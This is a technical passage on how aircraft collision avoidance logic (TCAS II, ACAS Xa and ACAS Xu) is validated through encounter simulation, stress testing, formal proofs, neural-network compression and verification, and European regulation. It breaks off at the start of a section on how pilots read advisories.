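Engineers use an encounter model to generate realistic encounters for simulation. To build it, they search radar recordings for pairs of aircraft that passed near each other and extract variables such as altitude, speed and vertical speed. They fit one probability distribution to these variables together because they are related. Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would produce airliners cruising at the speed of a light aircraft.

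The American models that Katz and colleagues describe use nine months of radar tracks and two Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each variable depends on the others. One network generates the starting situation, and the other generates the changes from moment to moment. If the aircraft are in contact with controllers, the model generates both paths together because the controllers' instructions link them. For aircraft flying visually without a controller, it can generate each path separately.

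EUROCONTROL built a European model from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data, recorded over nine countries mostly in 2015 and 2016. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) explains that some of the recorded pilots had been following TCAS II RAs, so the engineers removed the effect of their manoeuvres wherever they had a record of the RA. Otherwise they would have tested ACAS Xa on encounters that TCAS II had already resolved.

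The engineers also reset the horizontal distance to less than 500 ft in encounters where the aircraft passed within 0.5 NM of each other, treating the exact distance as chance. Any of these encounters could then become an NMAC if the vertical separation was too small. If all distances up to 0.5 NM are equally likely, only about one encounter in six would have been that close without the adjustment.

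A simulator runs each encounter with and without the collision avoidance system, using a model of how pilots respond. Comparing the two runs gives the risk ratio and separates unresolved near mid-air collisions (NMACs), which the system fails to prevent, from induced NMACs, which the system causes. Engineers measure alert rates mainly on recorded traffic, because the encounters in the safety model are all unusually close.

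### How many encounters are enough

Suppose that a simulation of N encounters produces k NMACs. The estimated probability of an NMAC is k ÷ N. Because NMACs are rare, the typical random error in k is about √k, so the relative error is

√k ÷ k = 1 ÷ √k

A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 NMACs. If the probability of an NMAC is p,

encounters needed ≈ 100 ÷ p

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces FAA results in which the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) between two aircraft with ACAS Xa or TCAS II was small but measurable. On one American set of encounters, the probability with ACAS Xa was 0.000174 per encounter. Estimating that probability with an error of about 10% takes about 570,000 encounters. The FAA's test used nearly 6 million, enough for about 1,040 NMACs and an error of about 3%. Estimating a probability of one in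 a billion with a 10% error would take 100 billion encounters.

Comparing two systems takes fewer encounters if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose TCAS II fails in 100 encounters and ACAS Xa in 84. If each system were tested on a different set, a difference of 16 could easily be chance. If both were tested on the same set, they might both fail in 80 encounters, with only TCAS II failing in another 20 and only ACAS Xa in another 4. Chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in a thousand times. EUROCONTROL used paired comparisons like this wherever it could.

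Importance sampling reduces the number further by generating dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic. Each NMAC then counts for less, according to its weight:

weight = probability of the encounter in real traffic ÷ probability in the biased simulation

estimated p = sum of the weights of all NMACs ÷ N

Suppose that near mid-air collisions (NMACs) occur only after a sudden manoeuvre by the intruder, that one encounter in 1,000 includes such a manoeuvre, and that 10% of those end in an NMAC. The probability of an NMAC is then 0.0001 per encounter, so engineers would have to simulate about a million encounters directly to see 100 NMACs. If they put the manoeuvre into half of all encounters, 2,000 encounters produce about 100. They then weight each NMAC by the manoeuvre's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002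 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails in 1 in 20,000 ordinary encounters, which involve no sudden manoeuvre. These failures raise the total risk by half, but the 1,000 ordinary encounters in the biased simulation have only about a 5% chance of including at least one. The engineers would usually miss a third of the true risk and have no sign that anything was wrong. Katz and colleagues note that a suitable bias is hard to choose. One remedy, the cross-entropy method, starts with a guessed bias and adjusts it over several rounds of simulation, but it can also overlook a kind of failure that never appears in the early rounds.

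### Searching for the most likely failures

Engineers can have a precise risk ratio and still have little idea what the remaining failures look like. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues give risk ratios of 0.0028 for an ACAS X prototype and 0.008 for TCAS II, based on 1.5 million encounters between equipped aircraft. They point out that collecting a useful set of near mid-air collisions this way would take a very large number of simulations.

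Adaptive stress testing searches for failures directly. The FAA supplied the ACAS X prototypes as compiled software, so the testers could run the logic but not inspect it. At each step, a search algorithm selects the random inputs that determine how the pilots fly when they are not following an RA. It gives each complete encounter a score:

score = sum of the logarithms of the probability of each step + a bonus for an NMAC, or − the miss distance if there is no NMAC

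The algorithm tries many continuations of an encounter and spends most of its effort on those with the best scores so far. A continuation scores better if the aircraft pass closer together, which steers the search towards collisions. It also scores better if the manoeuvres are more probable, so the search favours ordinary flying over bizarre manoeuvres.

The search found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, while ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. The algorithm was designed to steer the aircraft together, so the 18% is not a failure rate. An unsuccessful search also does not prove that an encounter is safe.

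In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the 5 seconds before the pilots responded, so a pilot with an RA to climb started from below the intruder. Other failures involved a fast turn combined with a fast descent, or a pilot who first manoeuvred against the RA.

The search found NMACs from 25 of 100 starting situations with three aircraft. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting restrictions from the other two. Levelling off usually works when only one aircraft receives such restrictions, but here all three received an RA for the same vertical speed and kept converging. The ACAS X developers already knew of this fault, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it.

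Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which only one of the two systems fails. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 NMACs that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS II. In one ACAS X failure, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 4,200 ft per minute. ACAS X issued level-off RAs to both, but they passed through each other's altitude before they could level off. It then strengthened both RAs in their original directions, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS II issued no RA and the aircraft passed safely.

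The testers judged all the ACAS X-only failures to be very rare in real operations. They also noted that ACAS X's later alerts prevent many nuisance alerts but leave less time to respond when vertical speeds are high. The search could find these encounters without knowledge of the logic, but people had to work out what had gone wrong and whether it was worth fixing.

### Who decides what a nuisance alert is worth

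The designers use the results of these tests to adjust the penalties in the model and calculate a new table. Holland and colleagues went through this cycle nine times in 15 months. After each round, reviewers compared ACAS X with TCAS II on every measure and ranked the areas that needed improvement. The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS II but issued more RAs to climb or descend, which are the most disruptive kind. The team raised the penalty for alerting and added the penalty for large changes in vertical speed. The ninth version issued 28% fewer disruptive RAs than TCAS II. By comparison, the few changes in TCAS II version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate.

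Repeating all the simulations after every change takes a lot of computing time. Engineers can fit a surrogate model, a quick statistical approximation that predicts the results from the penalties set in the logic, and run full simulations only for the most promising designs. But they still have to decide which results are best.

Katz and colleagues suggest preference elicitation for this purpose. Most people find it hard to say how many nuisance alerts one NMAC is worth, but they can choose between two designs. Consider three designs tested over the same amount of traffic:

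| Design | NMACs | Nuisance alerts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6,000 |
| B | 50 | 4,000 |
| C | 45 | 3,500 |

Someone who prefers A to B accepts 2,000 more alerts to avoid 10 NMACs, so for that person avoiding one NMAC is worth at least 200 alerts. If the same person prefers C to A, they would not accept 2,500 more alerts to avoid 5 NMACs, so avoiding one is worth at most 500. Further choices narrow the range. The engineers use the result as a weight for scoring complete designs, and they or an optimiser then look for the costs that produce the best score. Fewer than one NMAC in ten is thought to end in a collision, so 200 to 500 alerts per NMAC corresponds to at least 2,000 to 5,000 per collision.

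No single person sets this weight. Katz and colleagues list the FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, manufacturers and pilots' associations among those whose preferences count. The designers also avoided much of the need to choose a weight by requiring ACAS X to match or beat TCAS II on every measure. If a new design has fewer NMACs and fewer nuisance alerts, it is better on these two measures however they are weighted.

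When measures conflict, the standards committees of RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, decide by consensus. The committees include regulators, manufacturers, airlines, system designers, and pilots' and controllers' unions. Passengers bear most of the risk of a collision, but Katz and colleagues list no separate representative for them, so they depend on the regulators to speak for them.

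### Test flights, standards and certification

Flight tests check whether the simulations resemble reality. During the development of ACAS Xa, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters in two major campaigns, always keeping a safe distance. The team used the recordings to correct its simulation tools, collected pilots' opinions of the alerts and found several performance problems. The flights could not measure the risk ratio, because even if the crews had taken no extra precautions, 279 encounters would produce an average of only 0.05 near mid-air collisions at the probability in the FAA's simulations.

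Line pilots, who fly the aircraft in normal service, then tested ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months. The trial led to changes in the TA logic and in how the system tracks other aircraft. A similar trial of TCAS had led its designers to raise the altitude below which it stops alerting, so the inhibits that mattered in the Potomac collision partly reflect experience in service.

RTCA and EUROCAE publish the agreed design as a standard that includes the logic itself, written in pseudocode for TCAS II and in the programming language Julia for ACAS X. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) each issue an order telling manufacturers how to build equipment to the standard. Manufacturers must then show that their units comply and get approval to install them on each type of aircraft. They have some freedom in how they write the software that tracks other aircraft,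 so evidence about the standard design does not cover everything in a finished unit.

### The European validation of ACAS Xa

European regulators also needed to know whether ACAS Xa would work in European traffic, so EUROCONTROL tested CP1, the version with the first change proposal to the original standard, against TCAS II version 7.1. The encounters used to test safety were equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. Running them with different combinations of equipment and behaviour took about 140 million simulations and three months of cloud computing.

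In the table below, "ADS-B" refers to the intruder's equipment. The first three rows are risk ratios from the encounter model, and the others are counts from the 12 million hours of recorded traffic.

| Measure | TCAS II 7.1 | ACAS Xa CP1 |
|---|---|---|
| All encounters, pilots follow RAs | 0.049 | 0.042 without ADS-B, 0.037 with it |
| Both aircraft equipped, one pilot ignores RAs | 0.039 | 0.021 |
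| Both equipped, 5,000–13,500 ft, pilots follow RAs | 0.0036 | 0.0046 without ADS-B, 0.0040 with it |
| RAs issued | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters with a corrective RA | 84 of 86 | 73 of 86 |
| RAs without a TA at least 5 seconds earlier, unequipped intruder | 71 | 104 |
| Deviations of more than 300 ft, unequipped intruder | 71 | 99 |

ACAS Xa was safer overall and issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories. But it missed two of the ten criteria that SESAR had given top priority in 2015, which SESAR defined as requirements the system must meet. EUROCONTROL treated the criteria only as a guide because SESAR had written them for developing ACAS Xa, not for approving it.

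One failure was the higher risk between 5,000 and 13,500 ft. It came mostly from encounters in which one aircraft followed the other up or down and ACAS Xa issued a "level off" RA that required them to cross in altitude. EUROCONTROL argued that better performance with unresponsive pilots makes up for this. The risk ratio in this band rises by up to 0.001 when both pilots comply, but the ratio across all altitudes falls by about 0.018 when one does not. ACAS Xa is therefore safer on balance if more than about 1 pilot in 18 fails to follow an RA, and EUROCONTROL says the share is higher. The argument is sound if those figures are right, but it means the new logic is safer in this altitude band only because pilots often do not follow its RAs.

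The other failure was that ACAS Xa issued no corrective RA in 13 very close encounters, compared with 2 for TCAS II. The aircraft in these encounters were converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no substantial effect on collision risk. Working groups from RTCA and EUROCAE accepted the missing RAs as part of the trade-off for fewer alerts. In the same traffic, ACAS Xa issued 986 fewer RAs than TCAS II, or about 90 for each additional very close encounter without a corrective RA.

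That may well be a good trade, but the low collision risk does not fully address the criterion, which SESAR had included because pilots would want an RA in these encounters. The committees kept the logic as it was, leaving pilots to adjust their expectations. EUROCONTROL recommended that training material tell crews that some very close encounters produce no RA, and that a TA does not always come in good time before an RA.

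EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa for European operations, with monitoring from its introduction. It also recommended assessing whether more small aircraft should broadcast ADS-B.

### Whether testing can replace understanding

There is a good case for trusting tests over anyone's understanding of the logic. In both TCAS II and the first ACAS X tables, simulations exposed the repeated reversals, which the designers had not foreseen. Formal proofs can cover every case within their assumptions, but so far they have mostly been done for simplified versions of the system.

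These results, however, depend most on how pilots are assumed to respond. In EUROCONTROL's standard pilot model, the pilot follows every RA correctly and on time. When both pilots do this, the risk ratio for two equipped aircraft is below 0.002 with either system. When one ignores the RAs, it rises to 0.039 with TCAS II and 0.021 with ACAS Xa. Pilot behaviour therefore changes the risk by a factor of ten or more, compared with less than two for the choice of system. Real pilots also respond late, weakly or in the wrong direction, which the European simulations did not include.

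The encounters may also be unrepresentative. EUROCONTROL generated its 30 billion flight hours from 12 million recorded ones, and only 22,876 recorded encounters contributed to the safety model. The model can combine their features in new ways, and more simulation reduces the random error, but neither can add kinds of behaviour that are missing from the recordings. EUROCONTROL also had too few recorded encounters with three or more aircraft to model them reliably. Traffic has changed since engineers built the earlier European models. Aircraft now fly higher, descend at more varied speeds and follow fixed routes less often. The new model does not predict further changes.

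The choice of encounters can change the result considerably. In the FAA figures that Lee and colleagues reproduce, the same version of ACAS Xa reduced the probability of an NMAC by about 20% on one general set of encounters and 17% on another. On a third set, which imitates the two aircraft descending together at Überlingen, it reduced the probability by 54%, but the probability with ACAS Xa was still about 100 times higher than on the first set. EUROCONTROL developed the third set after the accident and acknowledges that its previous general model did not represent such encounters adequately.

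Testing therefore reduces how much people need to understand, but someone still has to know enough about the logic, the pilots and the traffic to choose encounters that could expose a weakness and to trace a bad result to its cause. At 5,000 to 13,500 ft, for example, the numbers alone showed only that ACAS Xa did worse. Engineers had to examine individual encounters to find the crossing "level off" RAs that caused this.

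### What monitoring has caught

Monitoring in service is meant to catch what the tests miss. Organisations such as the FAA and EUROCONTROL collect the RA messages that aircraft transmit and combine them with radar data.

Monitoring in service has shown where nuisance alerts come from. In American terminal areas, 51% of recorded TCAS alerts came from encounters in which aircraft were visually maintaining 500 ft of vertical separation, so the ACAS X designers made these encounters a priority. Investigations of Überlingen, the Japan Airlines near-collision and other incidents revealed a fault in TCAS II's reversal logic, which CP112E later corrected. EUROCONTROL found that the fault occurred more often than the tolerable rate for catastrophic equipment failures.

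Two more recent faults in newly built TCAS II equipment affected range tracking and hybrid surveillance, which uses ADS-B broadcasts to reduce the number of interrogations. Both went undetected during careful validation, and finding and correcting them took more than 12 months. EUROCONTROL warns that ACAS Xa could have similar problems, because its tracking has been tested for only tens of thousands of flight hours, compared with billions of simulated hours for its decision logic.

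Monitoring would take too long to confirm the risk ratio. EUROCONTROL's figures imply about one NMAC in 200 million flight hours with ACAS Xa if every pilot complies. All the world's jets would then have one every two or three years, and collecting the 100 needed for a 10% error would take centuries. RA messages also don't show when the system failed to issue an RA that it should have, so analysts have to find those encounters in radar data. They then have to decide whether the missing RA was a fault or, as in the 13 very close encounters, the intended result of the costs.

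## Checking and explaining logic too large to read

Simulation tests the decision logic only on the encounters that engineers generate. A mathematical proof can cover every encounter that fits its assumptions, including those nobody thought to simulate. But nobody can prove that ACAS X always prevents an NMAC, because some aircraft are already too close when the encounter begins. Researchers have worked out the conditions under which each RA is certain to succeed, then checked whether the RAs selected from the table meet them.

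### Proving that an advisory is safe

The FAA paid for such a proof while ACAS Xa was still in development. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) begins with a simple model of how the aircraft move. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. Ownship also keeps its course and horizontal speed, but its vertical speed can change. A pilot who follows an RA accelerates up or down at 0.25 g or more until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed, and then keeps at least that speed.

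The slowest climb that still complies with a "climb" RA therefore follows a short curve and then a straight line at 1,500 ft per minute. If the intruder is more than 100 ft below this path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally, no pilot who complies can have an NMAC. The safe region of the RA is the set of all starting situations that meet this condition.

Suppose that ownship is level when its pilot receives a "climb" RA, and that a level intruder will come within 500 ft horizontally in 20 seconds. If the pilot responds at once, the slowest compliant climb gains

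(½ × 25 × 3.1) + (25 × 16.9) ≈ 460 ft

Subtracting the 100 ft leaves 360 ft, so the RA is safe if the intruder is less than about 360 ft above ownship, or anywhere below it.

The model can also include a delay during which the pilot is assumed to accelerate in the wrong direction at a third of g, the worst case. With a 3-second delay, this assumption eliminates most of the safe region, and the same RA is safe only if the intruder is less than about 70 ft above.

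Jeannin and colleagues then used KeYmaera, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that no NMAC can occur in this model if ACAS X issues each RA only inside its safe region. The regions are formulas, so engineers can change the model's pilot delay or switch to a new version of the table without a new proof.

Finally, they compared the regions with the table at all of its roughly 649 billion grid points. With a 3-second delay, 2.3% of the points were counterexamples, where the table's choice was outside its safe region and another choice would have been inside. The other 97.7% include situations in which no RA could guarantee safety.

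### What the counterexamples revealed

In one counterexample, ownship was climbing at 3,000 ft per minute and the intruder, 1,200 ft higher, was descending at the same rate. They were 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 180 ft per second. Without an RA, they would have crossed in altitude after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 ft apart horizontally. The table issued "do not climb", which made ownship level off in the intruder's path, and the two passed 67 ft apart vertically. A major cause was an error in the table's estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, so the developers began to improve this part of the system.

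In another case, the table issued no RA even though the intruder was only 150 ft away horizontally and 1,000 ft above, descending at 3,000 ft per minute. If ownship's pilot started to climb in the next second, a "descend" RA issued after that would come too late. An immediate "descend" RA would have prevented the NMAC if the pilot had responded at once.

The 2.3% amounts to about 15 billion counterexamples, but not all of them are necessarily faults. In the model, the pilot follows the first RA indefinitely, whereas in many of these cases ACAS X would have corrected that RA later. Engineers still have to find out which counterexamples matter.

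The proof also assumes perfect measurements, a single intruder and no turns. The intruder cannot respond to an RA of its own, so the proof does not cover an encounter like Überlingen. The comparison excludes the online costs and covers only the grid points. ACAS X interpolates the costs between these points, so an RA can be the best choice there without being the best at any of the surrounding points.

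Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder may make the worst possible move at any time. They proved that, from certain starting situations, ownship always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, as long as the intruder's acceleration stays within a set limit. The proof needs some such limit because a more agile intruder could chase ownship down. But the existence of a safe manoeuvre does not mean that the ACAS X table selects it, and showing that would take another comparison.

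### Why engineers turned the table into a neural network

Researchers have tried to do without the table in ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft. Turns take more variables to describe than climbs and descents, so the table is far larger. Julian, Lopez and colleagues report in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the horizontal table originally needed hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it by a factor of 180 by removing points where its values change smoothly, but it still took up more than 2 GB. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

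Christensen and colleagues describe memory as an obstacle for ACAS X in general. That seems too broad, because Julian and colleagues report that a simpler compression method was adequate for an earlier version of the ACAS Xa tables.

A neural network replaces the stored costs with a long formula. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, sets any negative sum to zero, and repeats this through several layers until it has an estimated cost for each RA. Training adjusts the weights until the estimates are close to the costs in the table. Julian and colleagues penalised errors that could change which RA ranked best more heavily than other errors. Their network replaced 600 million stored costs with about 600,000 weights.

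Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did the same for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two simplified systems of their own based on early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu.

| System | Size of table | Size of networks | States in which the best advisory is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, horizontal | over 2 GB | 2.4 MB | 97.9% |
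| VerticalCAS | 1.22 GB | 103 KB | 94.9% |
| HorizontalCAS | 40.6 MB | 442 KB | 97.9% |

All of these networks are research versions, not certified equipment. *DeepSafe* (2017) reported that the FAA was exploring a version of ACAS Xu made up of 45 networks.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the ACAS Xu network had about 18% fewer NMACs than the table it was trained to approximate, and it alerted slightly less often. One reason may be that its scores for each advisory vary smoothly, while the table's scores jump from one grid point to the next. The encounters were mostly near misses, so the alert rate could differ in ordinary traffic.

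The network copied the best advisory much more accurately than the costs used to choose it. In 24% of states, the network's two best advisories differed from the table's or were in a different order. An investigator checking how close a decision had been could therefore get different answers from the network and the table.

### What verification tools can prove about a network

Agreement in 98% of states doesn't show what the network does in the other 2%. Testing more points helps, but a dangerous region can lie between the tested points. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method that examines an ACAS Xu network along entire lines through its inputs. The method revealed regions where the network advised a strong turn, surrounded by regions where it advised a weak one.

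Verification tools go further and check every input within a chosen range. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced one of the first and applied it to the ACAS Xu networks. An engineer states a property, such as that the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. The tool then searches for an input that violates the property. If there is none, the property holds for the whole range. Each unit of the network either passes on its sum or outputs zero, so the network is made up of many linear pieces, and the tool can rule out large groups of them together. Christensen and colleagues note that this approach proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, but that the computation grows exponentially with network size.

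Someone still has to judge whether a violation matters. *DeepSafe* used Reluplex to look for inputs where a small change wrongly altered the advisory. It found some in one of the 45 networks, but experts on ACAS Xu considered them borderline cases of little importance.

A proven property concerns only one decision, and a series of sensible decisions can still end badly. Julian and Kochenderfer combined such a tool with a model of the aircraft's motion, a method called reachability analysis. They divided all possible situations into small cells, 653,600 of them for VerticalCAS. For each cell, the tool found every advisory that the network could issue anywhere inside it, and the motion model gave every cell that the aircraft could reach one second later. Repeating this step covers all possible encounters. If none of the cells reached contains an NMAC, the network is safe under the model. The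 method may include cells that the aircraft could not actually reach, so a failed proof does not mean that the network is unsafe.

For VerticalCAS with a level intruder, the proof guaranteed at least 390 ft of vertical separation when the aircraft met, if pilots accelerated at almost exactly the assumed rates. When their acceleration could differ from those rates by 5 ft/s², the guaranteed separation fell to 101 ft. At 6 ft/s², the proof failed.

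It also failed when pilots could respond up to 3 seconds late. A pilot still following an earlier RA could pass through the intruder's altitude, which made the network reverse its advice, and this could happen repeatedly. Allowing only one reversal solved the problem, much as it had in TCAS II and ACAS X.

HorizontalCAS was harder to prove safe. The proof held only if both aircraft kept almost exactly to the assumed turn rates. Training the networks on a table with a lower penalty for alerting allowed slightly more variation, but it also produced more alerts. The researchers could not prove safety at all when they allowed errors of up to 5% in the intruder's position.

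These proofs cover every input to the networks but only a narrow range of pilot behaviour, and they cannot remove the risk created by pilots who ignore their resolution advisories.

### Safety nets

A safety net is a simpler way to handle the network's errors. After training, the computer compares the network with the table at every grid point. Wherever they disagree, it saves the correct answer in a small table of exceptions. In flight, the system checks the exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Earlier researchers had proposed the idea. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published the software and the first systematic study of which networks give the smallest system.

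The networks gave the right advisory at 99.65% of the grid points for HorizontalCAS and 97.77% for VerticalCAS. With the exceptions added, both systems match their tables at every point, and they take up 4.8 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 223 MiB for VerticalCAS. Even a poor network would match its table exactly once its exceptions were added, but it would have more exceptions to store.

The guarantee is narrower than it may seem:

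- It covers only the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest one, whereas ACAS X interpolates between them. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu covered the space between the points as well, but only for a small part of the table.
- It preserves the best advisory and discards the costs. ACAS X needs the costs to average over uncertain measurements and to choose an advisory when there are several intruders.
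- It guarantees agreement with the table, so any mistake in the table remains. A perfect copy of the table that Jeannin and colleagues examined would have reproduced all 15 billion counterexamples.

The memory saving also depends on the comparison. Christensen and colleagues report reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS, but they measure both against the 4 GiB that the ACAS Xu table would need. The two systems are only about eight and five times smaller than their own tables. A plain list of the best advisory at each grid point, with one byte per point, would take up about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, in each case less than the safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB. The method may be more useful for the full ACAS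 X tables, which are much larger, but these results do not show that.

### Trees that imitate a network

A proof can establish that an advisory is safe without explaining why the network chose it. One way to explain the network's choices is to train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. Decision trees are common surrogates because a person can follow their branches from questions about the situation to an action. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the network.

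Guo, Zhou and Wei (2022), in *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning*, tried this on networks that keep aircraft apart by telling them to speed up, slow down or hold their speed. This task differs from collision avoidance, and the networks make a decision every 12 seconds. Fidelity ranged from 47% to 98%, depending on the network, the airspace and the number of levels in the tree. Choosing among the three commands at random would give 33%. For one network, the best tree reached only 79% in one airspace and 88% in the other.

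Guo and colleagues illustrate the method with a three-level tree that explains why an aircraft slowed down. The tree uses the aircraft's distance from its destination, another aircraft's distance from its destination, and the distance to the nearest aircraft. The last is an obvious reason to slow down, but the first two are harder to interpret. This type of tree had a fidelity of about 91%, so it would choose a different action from the network in roughly one situation in eleven.

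The tree may also choose the same action for a different reason. Each branching point uses 42 numbers, and the simpler display highlights only the largest. The researchers judged the explanations by fidelity and by reading examples themselves, but did not test them on pilots or controllers.

Deeper trees are often more faithful but harder to read. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, limit the problem by building a small tree for the current situation and the decisions that may follow. If the system acts on the tree itself, the explanation is exact, because every action follows one of the branches. But the tree's decisions may be worse than the network's. Julian and Kochenderfer cite earlier work in which neural networks compressed the collision avoidance table better than decision trees did.

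Another method extracts rules from inside the network. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found 25 patterns in one layer of an ACAS Xu network, each of which leads to a particular advisory, and *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that extracts such rules for every advisory. An engineer can use the rules to break a proof into smaller parts, but a pilot would not understand them because they refer to the values of individual units in the network.

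### Sorting failures and learning rules from traffic

Engineers may learn more from an explanation of the failures than from an explanation of the whole logic. Formal comparison and adaptive stress testing can find more failures than anyone can examine one by one. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) presents a tree that sorts simulated encounters into groups and describes each group in words.

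Ordinary decision trees ask whether one number is above a threshold. This one can ask about a whole encounter, for example whether "at some point, the advisory is active and the pilot is responding". To choose each question, the algorithm gives every candidate a score and selects the lowest:

score = (w₁ × how mixed the resulting groups are) + (w₂ × length of the question)

Suppose w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0.01. An 8-symbol question that leaves a mixture of 0.50 scores 0.58. A 20-symbol question that leaves a mixture of 0.45 is more accurate but scores 0.65, so the algorithm chooses the shorter question, which has the lower score. The designers set w₂ to control how much accuracy they give up for readability.

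Lee and colleagues applied the method to near mid-air collisions from ACAS X simulations and to recordings of sign language. They report that the trees classified the data about as well as competing methods. They measured readability by the number of symbols in a question, which does not show whether an engineer would understand the groups. An error in a group's description matters less than an error in an explanation of a live decision, because engineers can replay the group's encounters and check whether the description fits.

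*World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) learns rules about dangerous runway situations from accident reports and recordings of normal airport traffic. One rule might be that two aircraft are in conflict if one is crossing a runway while the other is taking off from it. Such rules describe the traffic, not the logic of any safety system, though engineers could use them to check what a system does.

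AI models first turn the reports and traffic images into simple statements, such as which aircraft was on which runway. A logic program then looks for rules that fit every accident and no normal operation, and discards data that it cannot reconcile with the rest. Discarding data guards against statements that the AI models made up. It may also remove real but unusual accidents, particularly since a later step deletes any rule that explains less than a fifth as many accidents as the rule that explains the most. Experts choose the vocabulary in advance, so the rules cannot describe a danger it has no words for.

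Wang and colleagues report an F1 score 23.6% higher than a purely neural method's. The F1 score accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms, so it measures how well the rules detect conflicts, not whether controllers or investigators understand them.

### Proof or explanation

A proof is often most useful to an engineer where it fails. The counterexample with the two crossing aircraft gave the developers a specific encounter to replay and led them to the timing error. An explanation is more useful when there are thousands of failures and the engineer must decide which to examine first.

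A proof may do little to explain a particular resolution advisory to an investigator. If CIAIAC asked why the Airbus was told to descend near the Canary Islands, a proof might show that descending was safe, but climbing would probably have been safe too. A surrogate tree would provide a reason, but it could be wrong. The investigator would do better to rerun the actual logic with slightly different inputs and see what changes the advisory. This works for both networks and tables because they are deterministic.

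Regulators gain most from a proof because they have to judge all encounters, not just one. They still need simulations with pilots who respond late or not at all to decide whether the proof's assumptions are close enough to real flying. A plausible explanation is weaker evidence. It can reveal that a system relies on something absurd, but a decision tree that correctly predicts a network's decisions 91% of the time could also reassure a regulator when the network's worst decisions are in the other 9%.

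### What European regulators ask for

EASA set out what it expects of machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Christensen and colleagues explain that applicants must show that a trained model meets its requirements and behaves stably throughout the conditions it is designed for, and that statistical tests alone are not enough. They argue that safety nets meet several of EASA's objectives by checking every grid point, but EASA has not certified a safety net on that basis.

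Under the concept paper, two groups need explanations. Developers, certification staff and investigators must be able to find out why a system behaved as it did, and must have recorded data to work from. Operators need explanations that are clear, relevant to their task and early enough to use.

These requirements depend more on the technique than on how readable the logic is. The ACAS Xa table comes from optimisation rather than training on data, so guidance on machine learning does not obviously apply to it. A neural network that imitated the table would fall under the guidance, even if it issued the same RA in 98% of situations. Nobody can read either the table or the network in full. A proposed third issue of the guidance, still open for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote, would widen the scope from machine learning to AI in general. Whether that includes an optimised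 table will depend on how EASA defines AI.

The EU AI Act applies to aviation mostly indirectly. Article 2 exempts products covered by the EU's civil aviation regulation from most of the Act's direct obligations. Under Article 108, the European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include transparency and human oversight, and the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or override its output. For a collision avoidance system, the Commission would have to reconcile that ability with ICAO's rule that pilots follow every RA unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

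## Telling operators what the system does

EASA wants explanations to reach operators early enough to use, but a pilot has only about 5 seconds to respond to an RA. Designers can put a little information in the words and symbols of the alert and more in the manual and training. They can also add explanations that people read while using the system. The evidence on alerts and manuals comes from accidents and incidents, while the evidence on explanations during use comes mainly from experiments on slower decisions, such as where to divert an aircraft.

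### How pilots misread "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

Before version 7.1 of TCAS II, two-thirds of all RAs in Europe were "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which was one of the hardest RAs to interpret. It always required the pilot of a climbing or descending aircraft to reduce vertical speed to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 ft per minute. But the word "adjust" did not specify a reduction, and the pilot had to read the required speed from the display.

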